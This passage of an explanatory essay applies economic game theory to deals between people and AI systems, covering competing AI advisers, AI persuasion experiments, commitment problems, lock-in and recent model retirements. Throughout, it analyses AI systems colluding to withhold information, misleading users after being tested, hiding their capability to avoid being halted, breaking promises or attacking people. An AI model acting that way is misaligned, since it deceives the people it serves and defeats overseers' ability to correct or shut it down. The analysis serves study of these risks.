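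If the user instead tests all the models and deals only with the one that serves her best, she gets within 2ε without any assumption about how much an AI could teach her. An employer that tries several models and signs a contract with one developer is in roughly this position. Any developer can win the contract by offering what a fully aligned AI would offer, and the mix condition ensures that at least one would want to if the user were doing much worse. But she has to be able to measure how well each model serves her.

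In all three versions, the developers have to take each other into account. The paper illustrates what can happen when they don't with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only the odds will convict. The defense lawyer gives the same signal for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, the largest share that still gets them all acquitted. The judge averages 5/3 instead of the 2 she would get if she knew the truth. If the prosecutor knew what the defense was doing, he would gain by exposing the guilty half. Asking several AIs for advice therefore doesn't guarantee the truth if their developers don't respond to each other.

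### How close a mix of AIs comes to a person

The paper's experiments test whether a weighted mix of AIs can match someone's judgments better than any single AI can. In one, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the human and scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The same model, given 100 rephrasings of its instructions, stood in for 100 imperfect AIs. The best mix had about 52% less error than the best single AI. In another, the target was people's average ratings of films in the MovieLens dataset, and the best mix had about 75% less error. A simple average of the AIs did worse on the films than the best single AI, so the improvement there depended on the weights.

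A test on OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, compared nine language models with individual people's answers. Here too, the best mix of models was consistently closer to those answers than the best single model.

These results are encouraging but don't show that the condition holds. The experiments measured average squared error, while the theorems need a limit on the largest error over all actions and circumstances. A mix could be accurate on average but badly wrong about the few questions that matter most in a negotiation. Also, 100 versions of one model probably share many of its mistakes.

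The paper also simulates small versions of the game in which the user picks one AI from up to five or six. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user always got at least the guaranteed payoff, and usually more. In most cases, going from one AI to two improved her payoff significantly. The simulations allowed only one message, gave the user no information of her own, and assumed that the AIs reach an equilibrium, which the paper acknowledges is computationally hard to find even in simpler games.

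### What rivals won't correct

Competition gives AIs no reason to be honest about a goal they all share. Suppose each AI gains 20 whenever people hand over more computing power to AI systems. Any mix of their goals whose weights add up to 1 then includes the same gain of 20. People might get honest advice about which AI to deal with but biased advice about whether to give AIs property rights, unless they reward AIs for informing on each other.

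The paper's more hopeful calculation assumes that developers try to match the user's goals and that their errors are random and independent. With ten actions, ten possible states of the world and a tolerated error of 0.1, about 415 such AIs would be enough for a 95% chance that their simple average satisfies the condition. Adding more AIs wouldn't reduce a bias they all shared.

Developers could also pay each other to keep quiet. If company B gained only 5 from each sale while company A still gained 20, the mix condition would hold exactly, with a weight of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B. Honesty would raise B's payoff from 8 to 12 and cut A's from 28 to 22. So A could pay B 5 to say nothing, which would leave A with 23 and B with 13. Both companies would do better than with honesty, and patients would lose 2. If the companies met in many markets, fear of retaliation might keep B quiet without any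 payment.

Fixed conversation rules describe a model reasonably well if its weights don't change after release. The paper notes that they may fit less well as AI systems remember more and change over time. A system that can change its behavior could be honest while a user tests it, then mislead her after she signs up.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things. If developers can offer each user a different conversation rule, a version of the mix condition protects every user. If each developer has to offer everyone the same rule, as with a model that anyone can download, the AIs may reveal essentially nothing useful in equilibrium. A developer may hold back information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even if this hurts every user. Tailoring advice to each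 person can therefore help people when several AIs compete to advise them, whereas an AI employer that knows each worker well can pay each of them the bare minimum.

### A listener who can't tell

The user in these models knows how each AI will behave and draws the correct conclusions from what it tells her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that real people can do this. In most of its experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. The AIs included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Ordinary participants who acted as persuaders could earn a £10 bonus, and the other human persuaders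 could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with an unrelated chat | Extra points the AIs moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them then practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but the AIs still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

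The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a human's messages, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

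This weakens the step in the model where honesty wins the user over. Company B's AI gains from telling the doctor the truth only if she believes it over company A's. If A's AI makes three times as many claims and she can't tell which are false, she may keep prescribing A, so company B has little reason to be honest. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that training language models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media improved their performance but also led to harmful behavior.

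The persuasion experiments differ from a doctor's choice of drug, since participants lost nothing by being wrong and a doctor can see whether her patients recover. The AIs' effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. But that fading may not help much in a negotiation, where people could sign a binding agreement the same day.

People could require AI negotiators to write short messages and wait between them. These limits removed the AIs' advantage over the coached debaters, but they would restrict true claims as well as false ones. People could also show each AI's answer to its rivals and ask for criticism, a strategy that *Emergent Alignment via Competition* allows. In the persuasion experiments, each conversation had only one persuader, and people gave their ratings without hearing a rival's reply, so the results don't show whether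 people judge better when two AIs argue opposite sides in front of them. Milgrom and Roberts's result suggests that they could, if the AIs' interests are sufficiently opposed.

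## Whether a single AI is easier to hold to a deal

An AI system could be honest about its offer and still break the deal after people have done their part. When people break contracts with each other, a court can usually make them pay. If an AI system breaks one, people could at most sue the company that runs it, so they can rely on the AI's own promise only as far as it has reasons to keep it.

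### What an AI has to lose

Suppose a party earns a rent r from a deal in every period and can gain G once by breaking its promise, after which nobody deals with it again. It loses r in the next period, which is worth δ × r to it today, then δ² × r for the period after that, and so on. Those losses add up to r × δ/(1 − δ), so the party keeps its promise only if

G ≤ r × δ/(1 − δ).

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the right-hand side is nine times the rent.

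Take the AI from the earlier examples, which produces 60 units alone and 100 with human cooperation, while people have 10 without a deal. Suppose it could gain 100 once by breaking its promise, perhaps by seizing equipment that people had lent it. A single AI pays people 25 and keeps 75, a rent of 15 over what it produces alone. Its future rents are worth 9 × 15 = 135, more than the 100 it would gain by cheating, so it honors the deal. If two equal AIs bid for people's cooperation, people get 40 and the winner keeps 60. The winner then has no rent to lose, so any gain from cheating would tempt it.

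The promise holds only if people leave the AI at least 100/9, or about 11.1, per period, so they can get at most 28.9 rather than 40. This is still more than the 25 they would get from a single AI, so a little competition helps them. With a lot of competition, the promise becomes worthless. The limit depends heavily on how patient the AI is.

| Discount factor δ | Rent the AI must keep | Most that people can get |
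|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 34.7 |
| 0.90 | 11.1 | 28.9 |
| 0.80 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.75 | 33.3 | No deal holds |

At 0.75, people would get only 6.7, less than their fallback of 10. At 0.8, a deal is possible, but a single AI that splits the gains evenly would break it, because keeping it is worth only 4 × 15 = 60, less than the AI would gain by breaking it.

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about firms. When customers can't judge quality before they buy, a firm has a reason to keep quality high only if its price is far enough above its costs that losing customers would hurt it. Customers who understand this are suspicious of very low prices. For the same reason, people should distrust an AI that offers them 40, and if they do, the bidding stops at 28.9.

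Klein and Leffler's firms still compete for the extra profit, by spending money in advance on things they can't resell, such as a brand name. AIs could compete by paying people in advance. A rent of 11.1 per period, starting now, is worth 111 to an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, so two equal AIs would each bid up to 111 for the position. The winner would still have 11.1 per period to lose, and people would do as well overall as if they got 40 every period. But an AI would need to have 111 units up front, and people might be tempted to get rid of it on some pretext and sell the position again.

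All of this assumes that people notice every breach and know who was responsible. If they sometimes miss a breach, the single AI honors the deal only when its chance of being caught is at least 74%, because 0.74 × 135 is about 100. Identifying the culprit is easier with one AI than with four that could each have caused the same power cut.

### Somewhere else to go

The threat to stop dealing with an AI that cheats may not be believable. If there is only one AI, leaving it would cut what people get from 25 to 10. The AI could cheat, apologize and offer the old terms again, and people who thought only about the future would accept. An AI that expected this would lose nothing by cheating. A government could ban all dealings with an AI that had cheated, but it might repeal the ban once people felt the loss.

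With a second equal AI, people could leave the first and get 28.9 from the other. They would lose nothing by leaving, so the first AI would have reason to take the threat seriously. A rival therefore makes the first AI's promise more reliable, as long as people keep the rival in reserve, don't use it to take away the first AI's whole rent, and leave only when the first AI cheats. An AI that expected to be replaced whenever a slightly better offer came along would have less to lose by cheating now.

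The rival may be no more trustworthy, though. If the two AIs had similar training, catching one cheating is evidence that the other would too. Leaving the first AI could also be hard if people had built their lives around it.

### How word gets around

A group may be too small to deter an AI from cheating it. Suppose an AI earns a rent of 1 per period from each of 15 towns and can gain 100 by cheating one of them. If only that town stops dealing with it, the AI loses future rent worth 9. If all 15 stop, it loses 135. Cheating is unprofitable only if at least 12 of the towns hear about the breach and stop dealing with the AI.

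*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that self-interested people can keep cooperating even if they never meet the same partner twice, provided they learn something about each new partner's past. A simple label showing whether someone is in good standing can be enough. In some cases they can cooperate even without this information, because a person who is cheated would start cheating others, and the prospect of cooperation collapsing everywhere deters people from cheating in the first place. That would be a dangerous way to keep AI systems honest, since a single mistake could set off the collapse.

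Greif (1993) found a historical example in the letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the 11th century. They relied on agents abroad to sell their goods, and an agent could easily have kept the money. Greif argues that the traders told each other about dishonest agents and refused to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this and argue that the traders also relied on courts.

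News about an AI is useless if the AI can change its name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem among internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. When a new identity is free, a cheater can come back as a stranger, so people have to treat all strangers badly. If newcomers had to work without rent before earning the usual 15, that stage would have to last 13 periods for an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 to lose 100 by starting again. Meanwhile, people would have to trust newcomers with very little, and honest newcomers would suffer along with the cheaters. Friedman and Resnick's remedy is an identity that each participant can get only once.

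Someone would have to issue such identities to AI systems, which are easy to copy and slightly retrain. This is less of a problem with a single AI, because it has no other AI systems to hide among.

But a single AI loses less when any one person leaves. Suppose its rent of 15 comes from 1,000 workers, and it cheats one of them out of 1 unit. If only he leaves, the AI loses 0.135. Cheating workers one at a time therefore benefits the AI unless at least eight leave for each one it cheats.

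Medieval merchants had the same problem with rulers, because a ruler who had promised to protect foreign merchants could rob one of them and lose almost nothing when that one left. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994) that merchant guilds solved this by organizing boycotts and punishing members who broke them. Without punishment a boycott tends to fail, because the ruler can offer special terms to the first merchants who return. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, stopped trading with Flanders, and two years later its merchants returned to Bruges on better terms.

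Rulers could also gain from merchant guilds, since merchants who felt safe brought more trade. Similarly, an AI that needed many workers might benefit from a strong union, because workers would have more reason to believe the AI's promises.

### Bandits who stay

Mancur Olson compared roving bandits with stationary ones in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything, because another bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who controls one area, does better by taking a fixed share and protecting people from other bandits, which gives them a reason to produce more. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed people heavily but defeated a large roving army. Many of the people he taxed preferred him to the bandits.

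Suppose farmers harvest 100 × (1 − t) units a year when a bandit takes a share t. He gets the most by taking half. The harvest is then 50, and he and the farmers get 25 each. He could also empty their barns, which hold 100 units, and leave. At a discount factor of 0.9, future harvests are worth 9 × 25 = 225 to him, so he leaves the barns alone. But if a rival has a 50% chance of driving him out each year, his effective discount factor is 0.45. Future harvests are then worth only about 20 to him, so he empties the barns.

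This is probably the best argument for preferring a single AI in a secure position. It depends on security more than numbers, because a lone AI that expects its developer to shut it down soon is in the same position as the bandit with a rival. Even Olson's stationary bandit takes as much as he can in the long run, and he treats the farmers well only because he needs them to farm.

### A partner that keeps getting stronger

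The calculations so far assume that the AI will need people as much next year as it does now. If instead its independence θ starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.1 per period, an even split gives it a rent of 15 now, then 10, then 5, then nothing. If it broke its promise, it would lose future rents worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 5, or about 13, compared with 135 when its dependence was permanent. Even if people took only their fallback of 10, it would lose just 26, so it would break its promise for a gain of 100 on any terms that people could accept.

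If everyone knows when the AI will stop needing people, the deal can unravel from the end. In the last period, the AI has no reason to keep its promise. People know this and don't cooperate, so the AI has nothing to lose by breaking its promise in the period before, and so on back to the start.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain how shifts in power can start wars that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose people and an AI divide one unit in each of ten rounds. A war would destroy a fifth of everything left and give the rest to the winner. Each side has an even chance of winning a war in the first round, but from the second round on the AI would have a 90% chance. If people fight in the first round, they can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 units. An even split in every round would give each side 5, so both would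 prefer that to fighting in the first round.

The AI can't make that promise believable. From the second round on, it could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per round from a war, so it will never settle for less. That leaves people at most 0.28 per round after the first. Even if the AI gave them the whole first unit, they would get only 3.52 in total, less than the 4 they can expect from fighting immediately. If the AI's odds rose only to 55%, people could get up to 6.04 by settling, so a deal would be possible. Goldstein notes that Fearon also found gradual shifts easier to bargain over, which makes sudden jumps in AI capability particularly dangerous. One of Goldstein's historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

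People may be able to stop AI development instead of fighting. In Mohseni's two-period model, they halt the transition to more capable AI whenever the later deal would leave them worse off than today's. Halting can leave both sides with less than they could have had. If the AI could commit today to giving people a certain share later, people would halt only when continuing couldn't benefit both sides. Mohseni points out that any device enforcing this commitment must bind an AI that may later be able to outsmart it. He recommends building such devices early, because people would have less bargaining power later.

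People also need to know when to halt an AI. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any highly capable AI they discovered, such an AI has a reason to look weaker than it is, even if it shares their goals. The result also requires that highly capable AIs are not too common. For example, if continuing is worth 100 to the AI and tests expose its pretense 30% of the time, it will pretend as long as doing so reduces its payoff by less than 70. An AI that still appears to depend on people may therefore have already stopped needing them.

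*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, gives a reason to make deals before it's clear who will be stronger. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each side values every doubling of its resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a certain 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each is far better for both, but once one side is sure to win, it has no reason to sign.

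The winner would no longer need anyone's trust, so the fear of a bad reputation wouldn't hold it to such an agreement. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, so that neither could win everything with a single breach. This would work only if each side could see what the other was doing and cared enough about the future.

People could try tying increases in a single AI's computing power to increases in their ability to shut it down. That would be hard if the AI improved much faster than their defenses. Several AIs that grew at similar speeds might keep each other in check, but they would need a reason to retaliate on people's behalf.

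### Small contracts instead of one big promise

If courts could enforce contracts with AI systems, people would have less need to leave an AI some profit as a reason to keep its promises. An AI that had to return the 100 it gained by breaking a promise would gain nothing by cheating, and people could safely take the full 40 from two competing bidders.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) makes the full case for the contract and property rights that Salib favors, and also proposes letting AI systems sue people who harm them. In its model, people and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

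Promising AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed wouldn't reliably help. People would lose something every time they honored the right, so an AI would expect them to revoke it. The right also works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack brings in 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to make the AI prefer obeying to attacking. That would leave them with at most 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, but then it could attack them. A contract not to fight also fails, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

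Salib and Goldstein instead rely on large numbers of ordinary deals, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. They leave out discounting and say that it would generally mean more deals are needed. This isn't always true with a constant discount factor. At 0.9 per deal, even an endless series of deals is worth only 30, and the factor must be above 0.9994 for the series to be worth more than 5,000.

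That is less demanding than it sounds if deals are frequent. With one deal a day, it corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.80 per year, which a patient AI could easily have. A year of trade would then bring in 1,095, about a fifth of what an attack would bring in. The model therefore works if the yearly gains from trade are large compared with what an attacker could seize. This could be true of an AI that still needs people for much of its work.

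Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help here too, by giving both sides a visible sign that people intend to trade. But they admit that peaceful trade depends on nobody knowing which deal will be the last, which is a problem if an AI can predict when it will stop needing people.

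Small contracts limit the damage only if an AI has to break them one at a time. If it can break them all on the same day, ten contracts that would each bring in 10 are as tempting to break as one that would bring in 100. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also let an AI keep its contract rights only if it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous. They accept that none of this would restrain an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. Mohseni objects that contract rights would fail sooner, once the AI gains more from breaking the rules than from trading with people, even if it is far from all-powerful.

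### Whether AI systems can trust people

People have to keep their promises too. A single AI that splits the gains evenly gives people 15 per period beyond their fallback, which is worth 135 at a discount factor of 0.9. Two bidders would give them 30 per period, worth 270. Competition therefore makes people's promises more reliable, even though it makes the AIs' less so. But people lose nothing by cheating one AI if they can move on to another that doesn't know or doesn't care. To deter this, the AIs would need something like the letters Maghribi traders used to warn each other about cheats.

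Training data could show AI systems how people had treated earlier models, but developers choose that data. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* would bar a company from removing evidence of its own violations from the data. Only a few administrators could use the tags that mark a statement as honest. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. Forethought presents this as a rough draft and hasn't decided which of the commitments a company could later change.

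Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a similar tag, which researchers would never include in experiments with invented situations. The post also suggests a list of situations that researchers would never fake, even without the tag, such as an offer to pay a model for evidence that its goals differ from its developer's. According to the post, a digital signature could replace the tag, but a model probably couldn't check one without outside tools, which the developer could have tampered with.

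The post's third proposal is to compensate an AI later if it helped people and harmed its own interests because they had deceived it. An AI that believed this could accept an offer without knowing whether it was real. Redwood Research proposes that companies save the models, and ideally their conversations, so that people with better tools could later work out what compensation was owed.

Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) relies on people whom the AI already trusts. The AI would suggest these people, and the company would sign a contract to pay each of them if the AI behaved as agreed. They would promise the AI to spend the money as it wished. No court would enforce these promises, but courts already enforce contracts between companies and people, so the AI wouldn't have to trust the company or hope that judges would recognize its rights. Nardo expects most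 of the credibility to come from particular people's records of keeping promises, rather than from legal or technical devices.

Commenters on the post raised two serious objections: researchers who felt they owed something to AI systems would be easier to manipulate, and an AI couldn't tell whether the company had really signed the contracts. Nardo has no clever solution to the second, but thinks an AI that could move freely around the internet would be harder to fool, because a video call with a trusted person is harder to fake than an email. That freedom would also make the AI harder for people to monitor.

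### Partners that last a few months

An AI model may not be around long enough for its reputation to matter. Developers routinely replace older software, and they may replace an AI model within months. Suppose a perfectly patient AI has a one in six chance of retirement each month and cares about nothing that happens afterwards. Its expected future income is five months of rent. If the rent is 15 a month, that comes to 75, so the AI would break its promise for a gain of 100. Even a market with only one AI at a time can therefore be a series of short-lived AIs, each with little reason to keep its promises.

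If the AI cared half as much about its successor's rent as about its own, and each successor did the same, the future would be worth 11 months of rent, or 165, to the AI, and it would keep its promise. The owners of a family business can keep promises for generations in this way. But models from different training runs may have quite different goals, and an early model may even be willing to help people against its successors.

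Deferred payment can give an AI a reason to keep a deal whatever it thinks of its successor. If trustees held 100 units and paid them out only after checking that the AI had kept its promises, an AI one day from retirement would still have 100 units to lose, or slightly less if it discounts the delay. This works only if the AI cares about things that happen after its retirement, such as donations to a cause, or expects people to run it again. It would also have to trust people to pay, and the deal depends more on human promises when the AI's working life is shorter.

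It isn't clear what would count as the same AI in such a deal. Forethought suggests it could be a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a single running copy with its own instructions, or a larger system made of many copies. A copy that lasts for one conversation has no future to lose, while the weights could be stored for decades. When a commenter asked whether today's systems are like agents whose identity and intentions last for years, Nardo agreed that they aren't. Until they are, the only long-lived party on the AI side may be the company that owns the model, and people would have to hold it to the deal.

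## How competition for humans can end in dependence

People can hold an AI or its owner to a deal more easily if they can take their cooperation elsewhere, and choosing one AI can make that harder. Suppose a hospital lets several AI systems bid to run its records and picks the best offer. Five years later the staff know only that system, the records are in its format, and switching would take months of work. The other systems still exist, but the hospital now has to bargain with one. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". The winning bidder gains an advantage over its rivals because it controls things that are useful only in that relationship.

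### The newspaper and the printing press

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) describe a printing press owner who installs a press for a newspaper publisher at $5,500 a day. This just covers the owner's costs, which are $4,000 for the press and $1,500 for running it. Once installed, the press would earn only $1,000 a day anywhere else, and the only other publisher who could use it there would pay $3,500. The first publisher can claim hard times and cut the payment to just over $3,500. The owner does better to accept, and loses almost $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, he could lose almost $3,000.

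Economists call this a hold-up. It can happen even if dozens of publishers competed for the press before the owner installed it. The owner can hold up the publisher too, because a newspaper that misses a day loses that day's sales. He might invent a breakdown or threaten to remove the press. The threat works even if it's illegal, since the delay would hurt the publisher long before a court ruled. Klein and colleagues point out that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, whose books can wait for another printer, generally don't.

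People who deal with an AI system could be in either position. A worker who spends two years learning to work with one AI is like the owner of the press, because his skill is worth less to any other AI. A town that lets an AI run its water supply is like the newspaper, because it can't go a day without water. An AI that had invested heavily in serving one group of people would also be exposed, though it might adapt to another group faster than those people could adapt to another AI.

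### What rivals pay in advance

People may lose nothing from a hold-up that everyone expects. The standard model comes from the economics of switching costs, which are the costs a customer bears when changing suppliers. Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys it. In the simplest version, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

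If people can leave freely, each of the two equal AIs from the earlier examples bids 40 of the 100 units it produces with human help, in both periods. If leaving the chosen AI after the first period costs 30, the rival still offers 40 in the second period, but people would have only 10 left after paying to switch. The chosen AI can therefore pay them 10 and keep 90 instead of 60. Both AIs anticipate this, so each is willing to pay up to 30 extra in the first period to be chosen.

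| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is free | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Leaving costs 30 | 70 | 10 | 80 |

People end up with 80 either way. Farrell and Klemperer note that this doesn't require the customer to expect the later price, because competition between far-sighted firms is enough to produce it.

That is no longer true if the AIs differ. Suppose leaving costs only 10, and in the second period AI A can pay up to 40 and AI B up to 30. People who chose A could get at most 20 by switching to B, after the cost of leaving, so A has to pay them only 20. People who chose B could get up to 30 by switching to A, so B has to pay them 30. Someone who looked only at the opening offers might choose A and later regret it.

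The outcome changes again if the relationship has no fixed end and new AIs are always ready to bid. At a discount factor of 0.9, people get 67 in their first period with an AI and 37 in each later period. An AI that gave its established partners less than 37 would lose them, because they could get 67 from a rival and keep 37 after spending 30 on switching. Compared with what they would get if leaving were free, people get 27 more in the first period and 3 less in each later one, and the early gain makes up for the later losses. The chosen AI can therefore take the 30 only once, spread over many periods, and not in every period.

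That protection depends on rivals continuing to bid. If they give up, the chosen AI can cut the payment from 37 to 10. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs make rivals more likely to give up, because a large new competitor has to persuade other firms' customers to pay the cost of moving. In 2001 the UK Competition Commission blocked a merger between the banks Lloyds TSB and Abbey National, although Abbey National had only 5% of the personal banking market. It reasoned in part that small banks are especially valuable in a market with switching costs, since they have fewer locked-in customers to exploit and compete harder for new ones.

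### When the early payment falls short

In the two-period model, people break even because the AIs can pay the full 30 in advance, the people who receive it are the same ones who lose later, and they lose nothing more than that. If any of these conditions fails, competition at the start won't fully protect them.

An AI might be unable to pay that much. If each AI has only 50 units to offer in the first period, people get 50 and then 10, which is 20 less in total than if leaving were free. An AI might also be unwilling, because generous opening offers attract people who take the money and leave. A short-lived AI has little reason to pay for gains it won't be around to collect. If it gives the second period a weight of 0.5, it will bid only 15 extra for the chance to take 30 later.

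The AIs could also spend the money on something other than paying people. Farrell and Klemperer mention advertising and marketing, which can leave customers worse off without making the firms richer. AI systems are already good at persuasion, so a bidder might spend 10 on persuading people rather than pay them 30.

Sometimes only some of the people who will later lose from dependence are paid for it. Suppose a town has 100 residents, and the first 20 to choose an AI effectively choose for everyone, because neighbors need compatible systems. The winning AI can later take 30 from each resident, or 3,000 in total, but it only has to win over the first 20. Competition could therefore push its offer to 150 for each of them. They gain 120 each after their later loss, while the other 80 residents lose 30 each. Something similar happens when a company takes a discount on an AI system and its employees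 lose their skills, or when a government signs a deal that binds a later generation.

People also have to be able to save what they receive. Getting 70 now and 10 later is as good as 40 twice only if they can put 30 aside. If they can't, and every doubling of their resources is worth the same to them, 70 followed by 10 is only as good as 26.5 in both periods. Payment in free services is especially hard to save. It could also make the dependence worse, since people will probably hand over more work to an AI while it's cheap and then have more to take back if they leave.

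Losing their fallback would hurt people more than the cost of switching. In the model, people who refuse every offer in the second period still have their fallback of 10, but it may drop to zero if they have forgotten how to do the work. An AI that expected to have no rivals left by then could pay them nothing, so it would have bid 40 extra in advance instead of 30. In principle, competition could still fully compensate people. But an AI that people can't leave might also be able to take back whatever it paid them, for the same reasons that an AI growing stronger might break its promises.

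Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on balance, though some markets with high switching costs are more competitive than they look. Customers can also be harmed by lower quality instead of higher prices, and lower quality may be harder to notice in an AI that gives advice.

### Signs of dependence since 2025

Doctors may lose skills quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as a heavier workload, could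 explain part of the fall. A drop of the same proportion would reduce the fallback of 10 in the example to about 8.

People may also never learn a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced math with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints that teachers had helped write, largely avoided this harm.

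Both studies covered small parts of what people do, and neither followed people for years. Still, they suggest that performance with an AI is a poor guide to how well people would manage after losing it.

AI companies do retire models, usually on a schedule. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave customers six months' notice before closing these models to outside software. Any program that still requests one gets an error. Versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) stop working on the same day, so that investment loses its value, much as the installed printing press does when the publisher stops paying. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google instead automatically sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from December 2026. Customers' programs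 keep running, but the answers, speed and cost change.

OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output text. This looks like the second period of the economic model, but it is weak evidence of a hold-up because the replacement is more capable, and a smaller OpenAI model that costs less than GPT-5 mini did may be good enough for many customers.

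Ordinary users had some success in resisting the withdrawal of a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many complained, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that offers programmers models from several AI companies. Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and provide no new models in the meantime. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated them. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time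 to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that he also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. Truell had reason to play down the damage, but his customers had other models to choose from and could keep using OpenAI's by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure.

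OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. On December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and adds its most advanced model, Astra. OpenAI also got stronger protections over how customers use its models and what they produce (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, 2026). Neither side disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026), so it's hard to tell who gained from the threat.

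OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion. If so, both sides had something to lose, as the newspaper and the press owner did.

IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), written before the reversal, argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon, since OpenAI sells its own coding tool. A supplier that competes with its customers can gain by cutting them off, however much they are willing to pay. The simple two-period model omits this possibility because its chosen AI always benefits from keeping the customer.

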